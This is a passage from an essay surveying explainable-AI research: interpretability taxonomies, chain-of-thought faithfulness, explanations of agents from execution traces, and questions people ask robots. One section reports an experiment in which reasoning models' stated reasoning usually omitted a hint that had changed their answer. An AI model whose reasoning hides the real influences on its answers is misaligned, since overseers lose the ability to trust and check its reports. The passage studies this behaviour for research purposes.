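Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computations. They look for features, patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, and circuits, connected parts that carry out a task together. They can test a circuit by changing the activity of one part and checking whether the output changes. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used this approach to trace how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

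Reviewers disagree about how to classify this work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls it post-hoc and model-specific, which is accurate but also true of Grad-CAM. *From Understanding to Utilization* puts it under global analysis, together with probing. But the GPT-2 circuit explains more than one output and much less than the whole model, so it fits better under "cohort", the category for explanations of a group of cases.

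*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a field of its own. It separates the field from behavioural evaluation, which examines what a model outputs, and from input attribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter boundary. Their definition has four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out:

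- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network and not the system around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to real entities inside the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it identifies a step-by-step chain from cause to result.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that researchers can test.

LIME fails the second condition because its weighted sum is not part of the network. A probe fails the third if it shows only that a layer contains information about plural nouns, since later layers may never use that information. So the definition excludes some of the probing that *From Understanding to Utilization* groups with mechanistic interpretability.

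*Unboxing the Black Box* says that mechanistic interpretability gives an organised picture of a model, while other methods explain it only in specific contexts. This is too generous to mechanistic interpretability, because the GPT-2 circuit covers only one kind of sentence in one small model.

### Which of the old properties still work

The four properties from the older taxonomies still sort many methods, but each has cases it handles badly:

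| Property | Where it still works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | An outsider can prompt a commercial model but cannot inspect its weights | A model's account of itself needs only a prompt, but checking it may require internals |
| Scope | SHAP scores for one token are local | A circuit covers one kind of task, and an agent's run contains many outputs |
| Interpretable or post-hoc | SHAP is an addition to a finished model | A model may write its explanation while producing the answer |
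| Form of the explanation | Scores and heat maps are easy to tell apart | Text can contain a rule, a counterfactual or an invented reason |

Of the older categories, access to the model has held up best, because it depends on what the provider allows rather than on what the model produces. The division between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, which many older surveys put first, has become the hardest to apply.

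### Chain of thought as a hard case

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess an application. The model writes that repayments would take up a third of the applicant's income, that this is too much, and that the bank should refuse. This looks like an explanation of the refusal.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists chain of thought as a kind of local explanation. But the same survey defines a local method as one that builds a simpler, interpretable function:

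$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{local}}(x;f):=g$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* the prompt and *g* the simpler function. LIME's weighted sum fits this definition, but a chain of thought does not, because it is text the model generates and not a function that imitates the model.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) classifies such reasoning as a post-hoc technique, which is also doubtful. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But the model still can't be read like a list of five rules, because the text doesn't record the large calculation the network performs before every token. Attention weights are hard to classify for the same reason.

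Whether a chain of thought is faithful therefore has to be tested by experiment. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported one such test in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

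In most cases, then, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it. The argument could still have been accurate, since a model can describe real steps and leave out one influence. The percentages may also understate how faithful the reasoning is on tasks that require written steps. A model can often choose among four answers without writing anything down, but a long calculation may force it to write out intermediate results that it then uses. Difficulty alone did not make the reasoning more faithful in the experiment, since the models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of two question sets.

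Chaduvula and colleagues also warn that a chain of thought can be persuasive but misleading, though they cite a 2019 paper on attention weights to support this. The hint experiment is much better evidence. It suggests that people should take it seriously when a model's reasoning mentions an improper influence, but should not be reassured when it mentions none.

### From one output to a whole run

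Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a later flight. The agent reads early on that the ticket can't be changed, loses track of this, and several steps later tries to change the ticket and fails. Feature scores for the last step might highlight words in the customer's request, but they would not show where the agent lost the information. The execution trace might show this, since it records the agent's observations, intermediate steps, tool calls and results.

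Chaduvula and colleagues represent a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of the agent's internal state, its action and what it then observes. They argue that explanations should cover the whole sequence, because a decision that looks reasonable by itself may still contribute to a failure.

To compare the two approaches, they first applied feature attribution to classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other work. They measured how stable the ranking of features was under small changes to the data, where 1 means the order stayed the same. A logistic regression scored 0.86 and a small neural network scored 0.61.

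They then examined agents on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, which an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that involve finding information on the web, and there the agent used GPT-4.1. Another model, GPT-5, read each trace and flagged six kinds of fault without knowing whether the run had succeeded. For the airline tasks, the flags appeared at these rates:

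| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the task's state | 53% | 19% |
| Actions did not match the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Did not keep to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Losing track of the state was the clearest sign of failure. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this fault and 73.5% of those without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this difference of 36 percentage points as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative figure. The difference doesn't prove that the fault caused the failures, since difficult tasks could lead to both.

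The evidence is also weak. The percentages match 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's summary of the runs lists 22 failures and 28 successes. An exact test using the 19 and 31 gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this fault, or about 0.16 after correcting for all six faults.

AssistantBench provides even less evidence, because only two runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool, a mistake that Chaduvula and colleagues call decisive, in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But if 15 of the 33 runs were flagged at random, there would be about a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

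The direct comparison with SHAP has a different problem. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six flags, then used SHAP to explain that regression. SHAP ranked the mismatch with the goal, the loss of state and incorrect tool use as most important. It could not locate the step at which a run went wrong because its input contained no steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well attribution would explain an agent's individual decisions. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attribution could be informative about those decisions if researchers also recorded the agent's state and the other actions it could have taken.

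Their case for using traces depends more on the airline example than on these results. Even perfectly accurate scores for the inputs to one output cannot show which of ten earlier steps introduced a mistake.

### Explaining a run to the person who asked for it

Most tools that analyse traces are for developers who want to find faults. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, designed a framework for end users instead. It works in five steps:

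1. Software converts the trace into a standard list of actions and observations.
2. A language model splits the user's request into separate requirements.
3. At each step, the language model records whether the agent acts as if each requirement is settled, and what evidence the trace contains. Fixed checks remove any claim that does not point to a suitable part of the trace.
4. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label any mismatch.
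5. A language model turns the resulting report into an explanation and may use nothing else.

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two bridges is older. The requirements are the two dates. If the agent answers after finding only one, the framework labels the other "ungrounded", because the agent treated it as settled without any evidence. If a search has already returned the second date but the agent keeps looking for it, the label is "missed external evidence".

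The agent's own notes count as internal evidence. If the agent writes down a date from memory and relies on it, the label is "self grounded", which means its behaviour matches its evidence, even if the date is wrong. Vineis and colleagues state that they do not assess whether the agent's answer is correct. Users would need to know this, because they could easily take "grounded" to mean "true".

The researchers tested the framework on 548 traces from question-answering agents, 348 from the GAIA benchmark and 200 from HotpotQA. It produced an explanation for every trace. For comparison, they gave the raw traces to the same language model and asked for explanations. Even with up to 20 attempts per trace, the model failed to produce an explanation for 99 of them (18%), partly because some traces were too long for it.

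People also evaluated the results for 32 traces from 12 questions. A human annotator wrote a reference report for each trace. The framework's reports matched an average of 82% of the requirement entries, compared with 6% for reports that the language model wrote in a single attempt. Any error in an entry made the whole entry count as wrong, so the 6% may understate how useful the single-attempt reports were.

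Vineis and colleagues then compared human ratings of the explanations with those of an automated judge. These are the shares that received a positive rating for overall quality:

| How the explanation was produced | Explanations | Human | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 32 | 97% | 91% |
| Language model's own report, same final step | 31 | 55% | 68% |
| Language model directly from the trace | 23 | 22% | 83% |

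People rejected 18 of the 23 explanations that came directly from the trace, but the automated judge rejected only three of those 18. The judge may have given more weight to fluent writing and less to what happened in the run. On the larger set of traces, it rated the framework's explanations 0.62 points higher than direct explanations on a four-point scale. The difference in the human ratings was 1.35 points, so automated ratings alone would have hidden much of the improvement.

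The human results clearly favour the framework, but they come from 12 questions and one kind of task. The language model was a light version of Gemini 3.1, and a stronger one might explain raw traces better. Vineis and colleagues report no test with end users, the people the explanations are for. The ratings show that the explanations were accurate and readable, but don't show whether they would help someone notice a bad answer.

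An explanation that matches the trace perfectly may still not be faithful to the network. If the agent writes that it chose a website because the site is reliable, the framework can report that sentence and check it against later actions, but it can't determine whether reliability affected the choice.

### What people want robots to answer

A trace is useful for explanation only if it contains what people want to know. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, read two scenarios, wrote questions for the robots, and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them.

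The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. These are some of them:

| Category | Share of questions | Importance (1 to 5) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| The robot's abilities | 12.6% | | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
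| Why | 9.8% | 3.58 | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Beliefs, emotions and opinions | 6.2% | 3.53 | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | 4.01 | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

Wachowiak and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten questions in their study were why-questions, although these dominate research on explainable robots. People also rated why-questions the second least important category, but they averaged less than half a point below the top category, and no category averaged below 3.5.

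The set-up may have led to fewer why-questions, because most of the videos showed a robot completing an ordinary task, and people in the kitchen robot survey mainly wanted explanations when an action surprised them. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos in which the robot makes a mistake or breaks a social norm. The format also affected what people asked. Questions about details made up 36% of those that followed a written scenario but only 16% of those that followed a video, where people could see the details for themselves.

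The results partly support trace-based explanation, since a robot that keeps suitable records could answer most questions about what it did. But records of past runs are not enough for the category of questions that people considered most important, such as what the robot would do if it dropped a shirt. To answer these, it needs a simulation or some other way to predict its own behaviour. If it has neither, a language model may make up an answer.

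### Is this a return to goal-driven explanation?

Researchers now studying agents ask many of the same questions that researchers on explainable agency asked in the 2010s. They explain an agent's actions in terms of its goals, its earlier steps and the information it had at the time. The framework by Vineis and colleagues resembles a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, since it tracks a goal, the evidence for each part of that goal and the agent's commitments.

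The two literatures are largely separate, however. Neither Vineis and colleagues nor Chaduvula and colleagues cite Anjomshoae and colleagues' review of explainable agents or Sado and colleagues' survey. Wachowiak and colleagues, who work on robots, do cite Anjomshoae and colleagues' review. Chaduvula and colleagues present the change as a move from static predictions to agents, which is true of data-driven explainable AI but overlooks the researchers who were already working on explaining agents.

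Researchers also cannot simply reuse the older methods for language models. A BDI agent explains its plan by citing the stored goal it used to choose that plan, whereas a language model writes its goal as text. The text may influence what the agent does next, but the hint experiment shows that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer.

Vineis and colleagues avoid relying on such statements by inferring the agent's commitments from its next action. This is more cautious, but one action can fit several goals. An agent that looks up a bridge's date a second time may have missed the first result or may be checking it.

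A more direct test is to change the circumstances that the stated goal depends on. Suppose the airline's agent writes that it is looking for refundable tickets because the customer may have to cancel. Researchers could remove the customer's remark about cancelling and rerun the agent. They would need several runs because language models choose their tokens partly at random. If the agent looks for refundable tickets just as often, the stated reason probably had little effect on the search. Debrief tested the decisions of simulated pilots in much the same way. Docent, the software that Chaduvula and colleagues used to analyse their traces, offers only limited support for such experiments.

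People may be less interested in hearing about goals than the older research assumed. Only 16 of the 1,893 questions for household robots were about the robot's goal, probably because people could usually see what it was trying to do. They asked far more often what it had done, and how it knew that the food was ready or the dishes were clean.
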